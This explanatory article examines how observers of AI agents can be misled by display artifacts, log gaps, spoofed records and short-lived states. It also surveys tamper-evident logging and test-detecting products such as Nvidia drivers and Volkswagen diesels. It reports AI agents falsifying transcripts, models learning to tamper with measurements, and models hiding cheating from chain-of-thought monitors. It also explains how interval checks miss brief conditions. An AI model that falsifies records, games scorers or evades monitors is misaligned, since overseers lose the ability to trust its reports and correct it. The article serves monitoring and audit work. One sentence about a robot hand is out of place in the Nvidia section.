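# How AI agents can mislead observers through displays, logs and passing states

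## What an observer of an agent sees, and where it can differ from what happened

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to act over many steps. Companies use agents to write software, look things up and deal with customers, and much of this work happens with nobody watching. The people responsible for an agent mostly learn what it did from a stored record, a screen or a test result, any of which can differ from what happened. Auditors who read ledgers and regulators who test engines have long faced the same problem.

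The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, defines an AI system's monitorability as how well people can tell what the system is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence (*Technical primer*, 2026). In AISI's tests of new models, many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues anticipated in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026).

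### How an agent works, and who watches it

A language model only produces text. Developers make it an agent by surrounding it with code that assembles its inputs and turns some of its outputs into actions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls this code scaffolding. To run a command or open a web page, the model writes a request in a fixed format. The executor is the part of the software that carries out the request and returns the output. A tool call is one requested action together with its output.

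*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes the cycle of a common agent design called ReAct. The model first receives a message describing its role and another containing the task. Its reply can contain reasoning, commentary and a tool call. The reasoning, which a model writes before it acts or answers, is called its chain of thought. If the reply includes a tool call, the next message contains the tool's output, and the model then writes another reply. Each time, the software gives the model the earlier messages but leaves out its earlier reasoning. The transcript is the stored sequence of the agent's messages, reasoning, tool calls and outputs.

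Agent evaluations can produce more text than anyone reads closely, so programs process much of it. For AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, researchers collected 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel, from agents built on nine models and working on 71 cybersecurity exercises.

An observer is any person or program that judges an agent from evidence about its behavior. A monitor is an observer, usually another AI model, that looks for unwanted behavior during or after a run. It may read the agent's tool calls and their outputs, the chain of thought, or both. AI companies, outside organizations and governments already use AI monitors in training, evaluation and deployment, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A scorer is the program or model that decides whether an agent completed its task. Developers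 use scorers' results to compare models and, in training, to decide which behavior to reinforce.

### One test run, from event to verdict

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a program. The agent edits a file and runs the program's test suite, a set of 400 small automatic checks. Three of them fail.

The event is what happens on the machine. The executor starts a process, and the tests run one after another. Some create temporary files or start a small server and shut it down, and at the end 397 have passed. Most of this vanishes unless software records it.

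The record is what the software writes down, and it is already a selection. In Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, a command's output goes into a working file while the command runs, and the software then reads part of that file back into the result. Anthropic's documentation gives a default limit of 30,000 characters and lists a full test-suite log as an example of output that routinely exceeds it. If the 400 tests print 90,000 characters, the software reads back at most a third, and because the run failed, the agent receives only an excerpt from that third. AISI's *inspect_ai.model* gives a tighter default limit of 16 × 1,024 bytes for a tool's output in Inspect, AISI's software for testing agents. Such limits are reasonable because a model can take in only so much text at once, but the three failures may be in the part that the software cut.

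The developer usually looks at a display that a viewer builds from the stored file, in a terminal window or on a web page, and rarely opens the file itself. The viewer's settings determine which parts appear in full, how they are labeled and how unusual characters are shown. The agent's final message is often the most prominent thing on the screen.

The verdict is the observer's conclusion, and different observers may base theirs on different material. The developer reads the closing message and accepts the repair, while a monitor reads the tool calls. A scorer can ignore the transcript and rerun the tests. SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks taken from real software projects, uses this method. A solution passes if it fixes the failing tests and breaks none of the others. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of an attempt from its outcome, which is the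 final state of the environment. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

A scorer that checks the outcome doesn't have to rely on the agent's account, but its verdict can still be wrong. Anthropic's guide mentions a flight-booking task in which the model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better solution. The test as written counted the attempt as a failure because its criterion was too narrow, not because anything was wrong with the event, the record or the display.

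### Three kinds of difference

A passing state is a temporary condition that has ended, or not yet begun, when the observer looks. The small server in the example existed during the tests, but an inspection five minutes later finds no sign of it. An observer can just as easily look too early. Claude Code gives a command two minutes by default, then normally moves it to the background so the agent can carry on. Anyone who looks for the test results at that moment finds none, though they may exist shortly afterwards. To prevent this misunderstanding, the software includes a notice in the command's result that the command did not complete.

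A display artifact is a difference between stored data and how a screen or viewer shows it. Many are trivial. Anthropic's release notes for Claude Code list fixes for a message that overcounted copied characters when the text contained emoji and a dialog that labeled one-time scheduled tasks as recurring. Other artifacts could change a judgment of whether an agent completed its task. WebArena, a benchmark for agents that use a browser, checks the shop's own data to see whether an order went through, because a confirmation page can appear even when no order was placed.

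Log gaps and spoofed records arise earlier, when the record is made or kept. A log gap is an event that was never recorded, or whose record was lost. For example, Claude Code users on Linux can cap the memory available to an agent's commands. When commands exceed the cap, the operating system kills one of them, and the cap doesn't appear in that command's result. If the command was a test run, a reader of the transcript sees that it stopped and has to guess why. A spoofed record is a log entry that shows an action or output other than the real one.

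The distinction is useful because these problems need different fixes. An observer can resolve a display artifact by checking the stored data. With a log gap or a spoofed record, the stored data is itself at fault, so the observer needs a second source. The best is independent capture, which means recording an agent's effects from a place the agent cannot reach or alter. A tamper-evident log makes later changes to its entries detectable, but it cannot correct a false entry or supply a missing one. For passing states, the problem is when the observer looks.

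### Why checks at intervals miss things

Suppose a monitor checks a machine every *T* seconds, and a condition on that machine lasts *d* seconds, with *d* less than *T*. If the condition's timing is unrelated to the checks, it is equally likely to begin at any point between them. The monitor detects it only if it begins within the last *d* seconds before a check, so the probability of detection is *d*/*T*. For a 2-second condition and checks every 60 seconds, this is 2/60, or about 3%. Those checks will always detect a condition that lasts 60 seconds or more.

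The chance of catching the condition rises in proportion to how often the observer checks. Halving the interval to 30 seconds raises the chance to about 7%, and a 95% chance requires a check roughly every 2.1 seconds, about 28 times as many checks as at 60 seconds. If the 2-second condition occurs ten times at unrelated moments, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/30)¹⁰, or about 29%, and with fifty occurrences it is about 82%. All of these figures assume that the condition starts at a random time relative to the checks. If a maintenance job always runs halfway between two checks, the observer will never see it. Choosing the check times at random solves that problem.

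Database engineers often face this problem when they copy changes from one system to another. The simple method is polling, in which a program checks the database for changes at intervals. *What Is Change Data Capture and Why Should You Care?* (Morling, 2023) points out that polling can miss a record that appears and disappears quickly enough, however short the interval. Very frequent polling also overloads the database. Change data capture instead reads the transaction log, where the database writes each change as it takes effect. Red Hat's *What is change data capture (CDC)?* explains that this method picks up the changes that fall between two polls. If an observer has a continuous record of changes, a condition's duration no longer affects whether the observer can find it.

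A recorder that reads a database's log captures only the changes that reach that log, so it misses a file that a test creates and then deletes. Agent transcripts have the same weakness, which is easy to overlook because they record tool calls continuously. A single call may start a script that runs for ten minutes and alters hundreds of files, but the transcript holds only the command and whatever text the script printed. A scorer that inspects only the final state misses even more, including any condition that ended before the check.

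### Accident, training and intent

The same difference can have very different causes, most of them probably mundane. Software often loses events and shortens output. AISI's release notes for Inspect include a recent fix for events from the sandbox (the isolated environment where an agent's commands run) that disappeared while another task was suppressing its own events. Another fix makes truncated logs raise an error, where previously they were read as empty. Some shortening is deliberate. According to LangChain's *HOOK TOOL OUTPUT LIMIT*, a reference page for agent software, audit programs receive the arguments of a tool call in full but its output only up to a set number of characters.

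Accidents of this kind can also mislead the agent. Ezell and colleagues describe a software agent that leaves a bug in place because it never received some of the terminal's error messages. If the agent then reports that its repair worked, the report is false, but the agent is not being deceptive.

Training can also make what an observer sees differ from what happened, even if nobody intends it. Usually, a model attempts many tasks, a scorer rates the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make highly rated behavior more likely. If the rating depends on a display or a few measurements, behavior that only makes those look right is rated as highly as behavior that does the job. This can lead to measurement tampering, in which a model makes several measurements indicate success when the intended outcome did not occur. A model can learn to do this from rewards alone, without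 any idea of an observer. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Baker and others that strong training pressure on the chain of thought, such as penalties for reasoning about how to cheat the scorer, can lead models to hide the cheating.

An agent may also deliberately make what an observer sees differ from what happened. Agents at OpenAI did this in July 2026, when METR (2026) found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, a figure quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026).

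Investigators can rarely tell from a single faulty record which of these causes produced it. They can try to reproduce the fault without the agent, and success points to a bug. They can also check which events are missing. A bug is unlikely to drop only the events that reflect badly on the agent, so losses that consistently favor the agent suggest another cause. This test can mislead, though, because a limit that always cuts the same part of an output will hide any failures printed there.

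### False statements and missing reasons

An agent can mislead observers even when the record and the display are accurate. If three of 400 tests fail and the agent's closing message claims that all of them passed, the message is a lie or a mistake, but the transcript correctly records both the test output and the false claim. Anyone who compares the two will notice the discrepancy. AISI's researchers give this as one reason to read transcripts, since two agents with similar pass rates may differ in how often they misreport progress or omit important information.

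Omissions from the chain of thought are harder to catch. A transcript can include every word a model wrote and still lack the consideration that decided its action, because the model never wrote it down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommends monitoring this text alongside other safety methods, while acknowledging that some misbehavior will go unnoticed. The text may also become less informative. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can both increase a model's ability to control what its reasoning contains.

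Whether an observer sees a false statement or a faulty record depends partly on what information the observer has. In Claude Code, an agent can delegate part of its work to a subagent, a second agent that works separately and returns a result. The first agent sees that result but not the tool calls behind it. If the subagent wrongly reports that the tests passed, the first agent has only that report, while a person who opens the subagent's transcript can check it against the test output.

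## Audit logs that reveal later changes, 1972 to 2013

A person who checks an agent's claim against a stored transcript assumes that nobody has changed the file since the software wrote it. Computer security researchers studied that assumption long before AI agents existed. They started with the wider problem of how to build a part of a shared computer that people could trust to control the rest. Methods for keeping a log that reveals later changes followed about twenty years afterwards.

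### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Many would write their own programs, and a hostile user could try to take over the operating system, the only thing that kept one user's data from another. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the conclusions of a panel that the Air Force had asked for a research plan. The panel thought existing systems had no adequate defense against such a user, because their designers had assumed that any violation would be accidental. Hiring experts to attack a system couldn't prove it secure, because a team that failed might have missed a flaw. Every such team that the panel knew of had got in.

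The panel's central idea was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for it:

- Nobody can tamper with it, since its checks would then be worth nothing.
- The system always invokes it. If some programs are exempt, they have become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same requirements.
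- It is small enough for people to analyze and test completely. Otherwise they have no basis for certifying that it works.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system for a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and several teams had already broken into it.

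The same requirements apply to the software that records an agent's tool calls. Every call must pass through it for the log to be complete, and the agent must be unable to alter it for the log to be reliable. According to Anderson's second volume, the audit facilities of the time existed mostly for accounting and were too inflexible to help security staff watch for break-ins or assess the damage. The panel wanted staff to be able to record everything done for one user while keeping a running record of certain communication lines, and to change what they recorded from day to day.

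### Why reading the source code is not enough

Anderson's third requirement depends on people being able to examine the mechanism. They usually read source code, the text that programmers write, but the machine runs a binary file of instructions that a program called a compiler produces from that text. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed that the two can differ even when the source code looks clean.

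Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, made the argument in his lecture for the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. He described a compiler that added a second accepted password to Unix's login program whenever it compiled that program. The compiler also put this behavior into every new copy of itself. A reader could check every line of source code for both programs and find nothing, because the alteration survived only in the binary. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects anyone from untrusted code. An assembler or a loader would have served equally well as his example, and he expected such alterations to be harder to find the closer they were to the hardware. He credited the idea to an Air Force critique of an early version of Multics, another operating system.

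Thompson's altered compiler really existed, according to *Trusting Trust*, notes by the developer thaliaarchi. A colleague in another department noticed that the compiler's binary grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, which a review of the source code would not have shown. That department rebuilt the compiler from assembly code, a lower-level language, and unintentionally removed the alteration.

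Twelve years before the lecture, Anderson had said that builders of a secure system should either certify that their compilers contained no "trap-doors" or check the compilers' output independently. The independent check seems safer, because inspecting the compiler's source code would not have revealed Thompson's alteration. Similarly, if the published source code of logging software contains nothing deceptive, that is some evidence that the log is reliable, but an auditor still has to establish which program was running when the entries were written.

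### Hash chains

A scientist's paper lab notebook has numbered, sewn-in pages that the scientist fills in order, leaving none blank, so a later insertion or removal tends to show. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, pointed out that a digital file can change without any such sign. At the research company Bellcore, they looked for a way to date digital documents that would be reliable even if the author and the dating service colluded.

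An author can send the service a hash of a document and keep the document itself. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, and cryptographers design it so that finding two inputs with the same value is infeasible. The service returns a signed certificate with the hash and the date. This avoids most of the problems with depositing full copies, which the service would have to store, could lose, and could read even when they were private.

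The service could still sign a false date. Haber and Stornetta addressed this by including in each certificate information from the one before it. The service can't give a document a future date, because the certificate would need details of requests that haven't arrived yet. It can't easily backdate one either, because other customers already hold the certificates that followed.

A log can use the same idea. Each entry gets a chain value that depends on the entry and on the previous chain value:

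h_i = H(h_(i−1), entry_i)

Suppose a log records the number of failed tests in three runs of a program's test suite: 5, then 3, then 0. In place of H, this example uses a rule simple enough to work out by hand. Each chain value is the remainder when 10 times the previous value, plus the new entry, is divided by 97. The chain starts from h_0 = 1. The first value is 10 × 1 + 5 = 15. The second calculation gives 10 × 15 + 3 = 153, which leaves a remainder of 56, and the third gives 10 × 56 + 0 = 560, which leaves a remainder of 75. Now suppose someone changes the second entry from 3 to 0, so that the second run appears to have passed.

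| Run | Original entry | Original chain value | Entry after the change | Recomputed chain value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 3 | 56 | 0 | 53 |
| 3 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 45 |

If the stored chain values are unchanged, a reader who recomputes them gets 53 where the log has 56, and knows that something is wrong at the second entry. If the person who changed the entry also replaced the chain values, the log is consistent, and a reader who has only the log will find nothing wrong. But the log now ends in 45, so anyone who noted the original final value of 75 can tell that the history has changed, but not which entry is different. Removing the last run would leave a consistent log that ends in 56, and again only someone with outside knowledge would notice.

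The toy rule is too weak for real use. Adding 97 to an entry never changes the remainder, so changing the second entry to 100 would give 56 again. A modern hash function with 32-byte outputs has 2²⁵⁶ possible values and no such simple pattern.

A hash chain can therefore show that a log is unchanged only by comparison with a chain value that someone kept elsewhere. Haber and Stornetta acknowledged that one way to cheat their scheme remained, which was to prepare a false chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. The company Surety put their ideas into use in 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) reports that the current hash was still appearing in the *New York Times* in 2018. Someone who wanted to rewrite that chain unnoticed would also have to replace old newspapers in libraries and homes.

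Haber and Stornetta also proposed a scheme with no central service. The author feeds the document's hash into a pseudorandom generator, which picks *k* other users, and each of them signs the hash together with the time. A cheat needs a document whose hash picks only accomplices. If a fraction ε of the users are corrupt, finding one takes about ε^(−*k*) attempts on average. With 10% corrupt and 20 signatures, that is 10²⁰ attempts. Even if 90% of the users were corrupt, about 440 signatures would make cheating just as hard. The drawback is that all those people (or their computers) have to respond promptly whenever someone wants a document dated.

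### Keys that the machine erases

Some machines can't send chain values to anyone for long stretches. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, a 1998 paper by Schneier and Kelsey, gives the example of an electronic wallet that connects to a bank's computer only occasionally. An attacker who takes over the wallet between connections could rewrite every entry made since the last connection and recompute the chain.

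A secret key makes this harder. The logging program can attach to each entry a message authentication code (MAC), a short value computed from the entry and the key, so nobody without the key can produce the right code for an altered entry. However, the machine must hold the key to write its log, so an attacker who controls the machine has the key too.

In a 1997 technical report at the University of California, San Diego, Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed having the machine keep changing its key, so that an attacker who breaks in today cannot forge log entries from before the break-in. They called this property forward integrity. *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001) gave definitions and proofs for a family of such methods and applied them to access logs.

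In Schneier and Kelsey's version, the machine uses key A_j for entry *j*, computes the next key as A_(j+1) = H(A_j), and erases A_j. Recovering an erased key from a later one is infeasible because it would require inverting the hash function H. A separate trusted computer stores the starting key A_0, so it can derive all the later keys and check every code. The codes cover the values of a hash chain, so one valid code also authenticates all the entries before it.

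If an attacker takes over just after the machine has written entry 500 and replaced its key, they find A_501 and can write whatever they like from entry 501 onward, with valid codes. To alter entry 300 they would need A_300, which no longer exists on the machine. They can delete entries 300 to 500 but can't write valid replacements, so the trusted computer will discover the loss when it next receives the log. Deleting the whole file doesn't help the attacker, because the machine registered the log with the trusted computer at the start, and a properly closed log ends with a final entry, after which the machine erases its last key. The one small exposure is that entry 500 is unprotected if the takeover comes after the machine writes the entry but before it erases A_500.

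Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that nothing can protect entries written after the takeover, because the machine then writes whatever the attacker wants. Cryptography can't prevent deletion either, so they recommended write-once disks or paper. They mentioned that Cliff Stoll, who tracked an intruder through networked computers in the 1980s, attached a printer to one of them for this purpose. They also pointed out that a machine with a fast, reliable connection to a trusted computer doesn't need their method, because it can send each entry there immediately.

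The method also requires that no attacker control the machine when logging begins. An attacker who controls it from the first entry can keep A_0 and rewrite the entire log at any time before handing the log over.

*Faster Yet Safer*, a 2022 paper on logging, describes KennyLoggings, a system that still uses Bellare and Yee's design. It runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and creates the integrity codes before log entries join the queue for storage. The paper reports an overhead of 8% to 11% on programs that log heavily, which many operators would probably accept.

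### Merkle trees and their proofs

Erasing keys doesn't help if the suspect is whoever runs the log. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) addresses that case. Its log sits on an untrusted server. Clients send the server events, and after each one it publishes a signed commitment, a short value that fixes the contents of the whole log up to that point. Auditors, at least one of whom must be honest, then ask the server for proofs. With a hash chain, an auditor would have to go through every event between two commitments to confirm that they belonged to the same history.

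Crosby and Wallach used a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) had similarly moved from a chain to trees for time-stamping. In a log of four entries whose hashes are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, hashing *a* and *b* together gives *p*, hashing *c* and *d* together gives *q*, and hashing *p* and *q* together gives the root. The root is the commitment, and a change to any entry changes the root.

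An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. For the third entry, the server supplies the entry and only two hashes, *d* and *p*. The auditor hashes the entry to get *c*, combines *c* with *d* to get *q*, and combines *p* with *q*. If the result equals the published root, the entry is in the log at that position.

Each level of the tree adds one hash to the proof, so a full tree of 2^*d* entries needs *d* hashes. An inclusion proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries therefore needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Doubling the log adds 32 bytes to the proof. Crosby and Wallach reported that proving one event's presence in a log of 80 million events could require up to 800 MB of data with a classic hash chain, compared with 3 KB in their prototype.

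An inclusion proof covers only one version of the log. The server's operator could drop inconvenient entries, build a new tree from the rest and publish its root, and inclusion proofs for the remaining entries would all be valid. To catch this, an auditor asks for a consistency proof, which shows that an older version of the log is the beginning of a newer one. Crosby and Wallach call it an incremental proof.

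Suppose an auditor saved the root when the example log had only three entries. In the form of tree that Certificate Transparency (described below) uses, that root was the hash of *p* and *c*. Now the log has a fourth entry, and the server supplies *p*, *c* and *d*. The auditor first combines *p* with *c* and compares the result with the old root, then combines *c* with *d* to get *q*, combines *p* with *q*, and compares the result with the new root. If both match, the auditor can tell without reading any entries that the first three are the same in both versions, because a change to any of them would have altered *p* or *c*.

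These proofs protect a log only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach warn that if the operator knows nobody will audit a particular commitment, tampering with the events that depend on it will go undiscovered. Their clients therefore pass each commitment on to auditors as soon as they receive it. The system needed only modest computing power even in 2009, when the prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and 10,500 when other hardware produced the signatures.

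### Certificate Transparency

The best-known use of such a log is to protect secure websites. When a browser connects to one, the site presents a certificate, issued and signed by an organization called a certification authority, which states that a certain cryptographic key belongs to that site. The browser can check the signature but can't tell whether the authority gave the certificate to the right party, and the site's real owner may never learn that a false certificate exists.

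In *Certificate Transparency* (2013), Laurie, Langley and Kasper of Google proposed recording certificates in public logs that anyone can audit. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, issued their protocol as the experimental RFC 6962. The logs are Merkle trees with inclusion and consistency proofs. A site owner can watch the logs for certificates that carry the site's name.

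A log may return a signed timestamp for a certificate before adding the certificate to its tree. If it never adds the certificate, the timestamp is evidence against the log's operator. Laurie's draft of the successor protocol says that outsiders can detect this kind of misbehavior efficiently and prove it to everyone. The IETF published the successor as *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021). Developers discussing *reference code for validating Merkle consistency proofs* (2025) could still point to one routine that served programs for both the 2013 protocol and a newer kind of log.

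The system adds certificates to the tree without checking whether they are legitimate, so a fraudulent certificate gets an inclusion proof as valid as any other. Because the tree is public, the site's owner can find the fraudulent certificate and object to it.

### What an intact log can still get wrong

Hash chains and Merkle trees don't detect entries that were false when the software wrote them. If 397 of 400 tests pass and the logging program writes that all 400 did, a hash chain will preserve that entry, and a Merkle tree will provide a valid inclusion proof for it. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge this limit in their own system, where a malicious client can submit garbage. They promise only that nobody can hide or alter an event undetected after it has been correctly inserted.

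Numbering the entries in a log reveals deletions, because a deleted entry leaves a gap, but it can't reveal an event that nobody submitted. Programs can also lose events on the way to the log, a problem that security researchers have since studied in detail.

One remedy is to prevent an event from happening unless it is logged. Haber and Stornetta imagined a telephone switch that could not process a call without linking in information from the previous one. The IETF's 2021 document describes a similar approach for certificates. Browsers are expected eventually to refuse any certificate that doesn't appear in a log, which would leave authorities little choice but to submit them all. This is close to Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the monitor. The approach works for certificates because they are useless until a browser accepts them. A temporary file that an agent's script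 creates and deletes doesn't need anyone to accept it, so even signed records of the agent's tool calls can miss it.

The operator can also keep two logs and show them to different readers. In the earlier example, one reader could receive the chain that ends in 75 and another the chain that ends in 45. Each version is consistent, so neither reader can discover the trick alone, but they can by comparing final values. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors regularly exchange the commitments they have received, or that the operator publish each one where everybody sees the same value, as Surety did in the newspaper.

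The danger is greatest when one organization runs the agents, keeps the log and is its only reader. A company could store every transcript in a Merkle tree and still replace the whole tree later without detection if it had never shared a root with an outsider. Sending one 32-byte root a day to an outside party would prevent this for all entries up to the latest root, and a year of roots would take up less than 12 kilobytes.

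## Products that behaved differently under test, 2001 to 2015

A complete and accurate log can still mislead its readers if the product behaved unusually well while the log was running. Between 2001 and 2015, investigators found software in graphics cards from two companies and in Volkswagen's diesel cars that changed the product's behavior when it detected a well-known test. The test results were accurate, but customers didn't get the same behavior in ordinary use.

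### ATI and Quake III

In 2001, reviewers often compared graphics cards by how many frames per second they drew in the shooting game Quake III Arena. A card's driver is the software that passes a game's drawing instructions to the hardware. The driver for ATI's new Radeon 8500 automatically lowered the quality of textures, the images that cover surfaces, in this one game. Coarser textures take less work to draw, so the frame rate went up.

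A graphics driver recognized Quake by name and lowered the game's picture quality to raise its frame rate. Reviewers exposed this by changing "Quake" to "Quack" in the game's program, which made the picture sharper and the frame rate lower.

ATI removed the feature after harsh criticism, according to Weinand in *RADEON 8500*. Weinand grayed out the old driver's Quake III scores because they weren't directly comparable with the new ones. Shimpi (2001), in *ATI's Radeon 8500*, found that with the corrected driver, the image quality was identical to that of Nvidia's rival GeForce3. AnandTech measured 209 frames per second for the Radeon and 217 for the GeForce3 Ti 500, a gap of less than 4%.

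The Register's *Don't give a frag about ATI's Quake III driver tweaks* (2001) defended ATI, arguing that balancing image quality against speed is a normal part of designing a graphics product and that players wouldn't notice the difference. That defense would be stronger if ATI had made the same trade-off in every game, or had told reviewers about it.

### The camera that left its path

Futuremark's *Audit Report* (2003) describes a more elaborate case. The company's benchmark, 3DMark03, drew several game-like scenes and turned the frame rates into a single score. Reviewers, computer makers and enthusiasts relied on that score to choose hardware. The comparison was fair only if every graphics card did the work that the benchmark specified.

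In a normal run, the camera followed the same path every time. A developer version also let the user steer the camera freely. When members of Futuremark's paid testing program did this with Nvidia cards, they saw that parts of the scenes looked wrong. The websites ExtremeTech and Beyond3D published similar findings, and Futuremark began an audit.

The audit found eight ways that Nvidia's drivers detected parts of 3DMark03. In a nature scene, the driver cut off the sky just outside the standard camera's view. Anyone who turned the camera could see the sky end abruptly. A second camera angle would also have exposed the simulated robot hand that later learned to look as if it was grasping an object.

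In a space scene, the driver skipped the step that clears the previous image from memory before the card draws the next one. Skipping it throughout would have visibly smeared the stars, so the driver resumed clearing whenever the standard camera showed outer space. With the free camera, an auditor could stay outside the spaceship for the whole test and watch the smearing start and stop. According to a forum thread, *Nvida cheats on benchmarks*, Nvidia said early on that a driver bug had caused the glitches. But a bug is unlikely to stop at exactly the moments when the standard camera would have revealed it.

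Moving the camera did not reveal every change. For the water in the nature scene, the driver apparently replaced the benchmark's shader, a small program that calculates how a surface looks, with a faster one of its own. On some systems this more than doubled the frame rate early in the test. The water looked similar but not identical. Futuremark noticed the difference by comparing the image with the output of other cards and of a reference program.

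To measure the effect on scores, Futuremark made trivial changes to the benchmark's code, such as swapping two of the storage locations that a shader used. The changes didn't alter the workload or the correct image, but the driver no longer recognized the test. The score of a GeForce FX 5900 Ultra fell from 5,806 to 4,679, a drop of 19.4%. Futuremark reported the drop as 24.1%, which is the loss divided by the lower score.

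The same changes lowered the score of ATI's Radeon 9800 Pro by 1.9%, which was within Futuremark's 3% margin of error. But almost all of the drop came from the nature scene, where the result fell by 8.2%, and Futuremark concluded that ATI's driver had detected that scene too.

### Where optimization ends

Futuremark's audit distinguished legitimate optimizations, which make the driver more efficient and leave the image exactly as the developer intended, from cheats, which do less work than the program instructs. Ten days later, Futuremark and Nvidia issued a joint statement calling Nvidia's driver design "an application specific optimization and not a cheat" (reprinted in TweakPC's *Futuremark und NVIDIA*, 2003). The Register (2003) contrasted this reversal with the audit's wording.

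Nvidia and Futuremark both had something at stake. Hardware makers helped fund 3DMark through fees for its testing program, which Nvidia had left before the audit. Futuremark denied taking revenge and said its business depended on unbiased benchmarks.

The missing sky is hard to defend as an optimization, because it works only if the driver's programmers know in advance where the camera will point, and in a game the player decides that. The replacement water shader is easier to defend. If Nvidia wrote faster shaders for a popular game, its players would benefit, and many might accept a slightly different picture. But 3DMark03 is a benchmark, and the replacement shader made its score a worse guide to how the card would run games that Nvidia hadn't specially prepared for.

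In a later case, TechPowerUp reported that an Intel driver detected 3DMark Vantage, a newer Futuremark benchmark, and moved some of the graphics work to the computer's main processor. The picture stayed the same, but the score no longer reflected how the graphics chip usually worked. By then Futuremark had a written approval policy for drivers, and this behavior violated it.

Futuremark's 2003 patch didn't work for long. Tom's Hardware found that Nvidia's later driver, version 45.23, had made the disabled optimizations active again. These are its results for the GeForce FX 5900 Ultra:

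| Measurement | Driver 44.03 | Driver 45.23 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 4,729 | 5,715 | +21% |
| Game test 1 (frames per second) | 160.1 | 169.7 | +6% |
| Game test 2, the space scene | 37.6 | 42.5 | +13% |
| Game test 3 | 30.5 | 33.9 | +11% |
| Game test 4, the nature scene | 19.1 | 33.9 | +77% |

Some of the increase may have come from ordinary improvements to the driver. But the nature scene, where Futuremark had found three of the eight detection mechanisms, stands out. The patch had changed the benchmark once, in public, so Nvidia's programmers could study the new version as they had studied the old one.

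### Volkswagen's diesel cars

US regulators test a new car's emissions in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds. The diesel cars in this case were limited to 0.043 grams per kilometer of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and breathing problems.

European researchers had already found that diesel cars emitted far more on the road than the rules allowed. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, therefore hired a team at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on American roads. The team carried its instruments in the cars and compared them with laboratory equipment to check their accuracy. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported these average emissions of nitrogen oxides, in grams per kilometer:

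| Test | Vehicle A | Vehicle B | Vehicle C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory certification cycle | 0.022 | 0.016 | not tested |
| Highway | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| Los Angeles streets | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Rural hills | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| San Diego streets | 1.480 | 0.675 | not tested |
| San Francisco streets | not tested | 0.815 | 0.053 |

Vehicle A emitted 15 to 35 times the limit on the road and Vehicle B 5 to 20 times, though both were well within it in the laboratory. The team warmed up the engines before each road test, so cold engines couldn't explain the gap. Vehicle C stayed close to the limit everywhere except in the hills, which showed that the routes could be driven cleanly.

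The report didn't name the cars or accuse anyone of cheating. It treated the good laboratory results as further confirmation that Vehicles A and B were operating as intended. It listed an undersized catalyst and a control strategy that saved exhaust fluid among the possible explanations for Vehicle B's emissions. This caution was reasonable, because road measurements can show that a car emits too much without showing why. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that both cars were Volkswagens.

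Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. In December 2014 it began a voluntary recall of about 500,000 cars to install new software. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) tested repaired cars and found that their emissions were still too high. The following summer, CARB and the US Environmental Protection Agency told Volkswagen that they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained the results. On September 3, 2015, the company admitted that its software could detect whether a car was in a test laboratory or on the road.

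This sequence comes from a hearing that the U.S. House of Representatives (2016) published. At the hearing, Michael Horn, head of Volkswagen's American business, apologized and agreed that the earlier explanations had been false. He said he had learned of the software only days before the admission. The company's testing center in California probably couldn't have discovered the problem because, as Horn understood it, the staff tested cars on rollers and did no independent road tests.

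On September 18, 2015, the EPA issued Volkswagen a notice of violation, announced in CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The notice covered about 482,000 cars that emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Christopher Grundler, who ran the EPA's vehicle emissions program, testified that the cars' software recognized a test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running.

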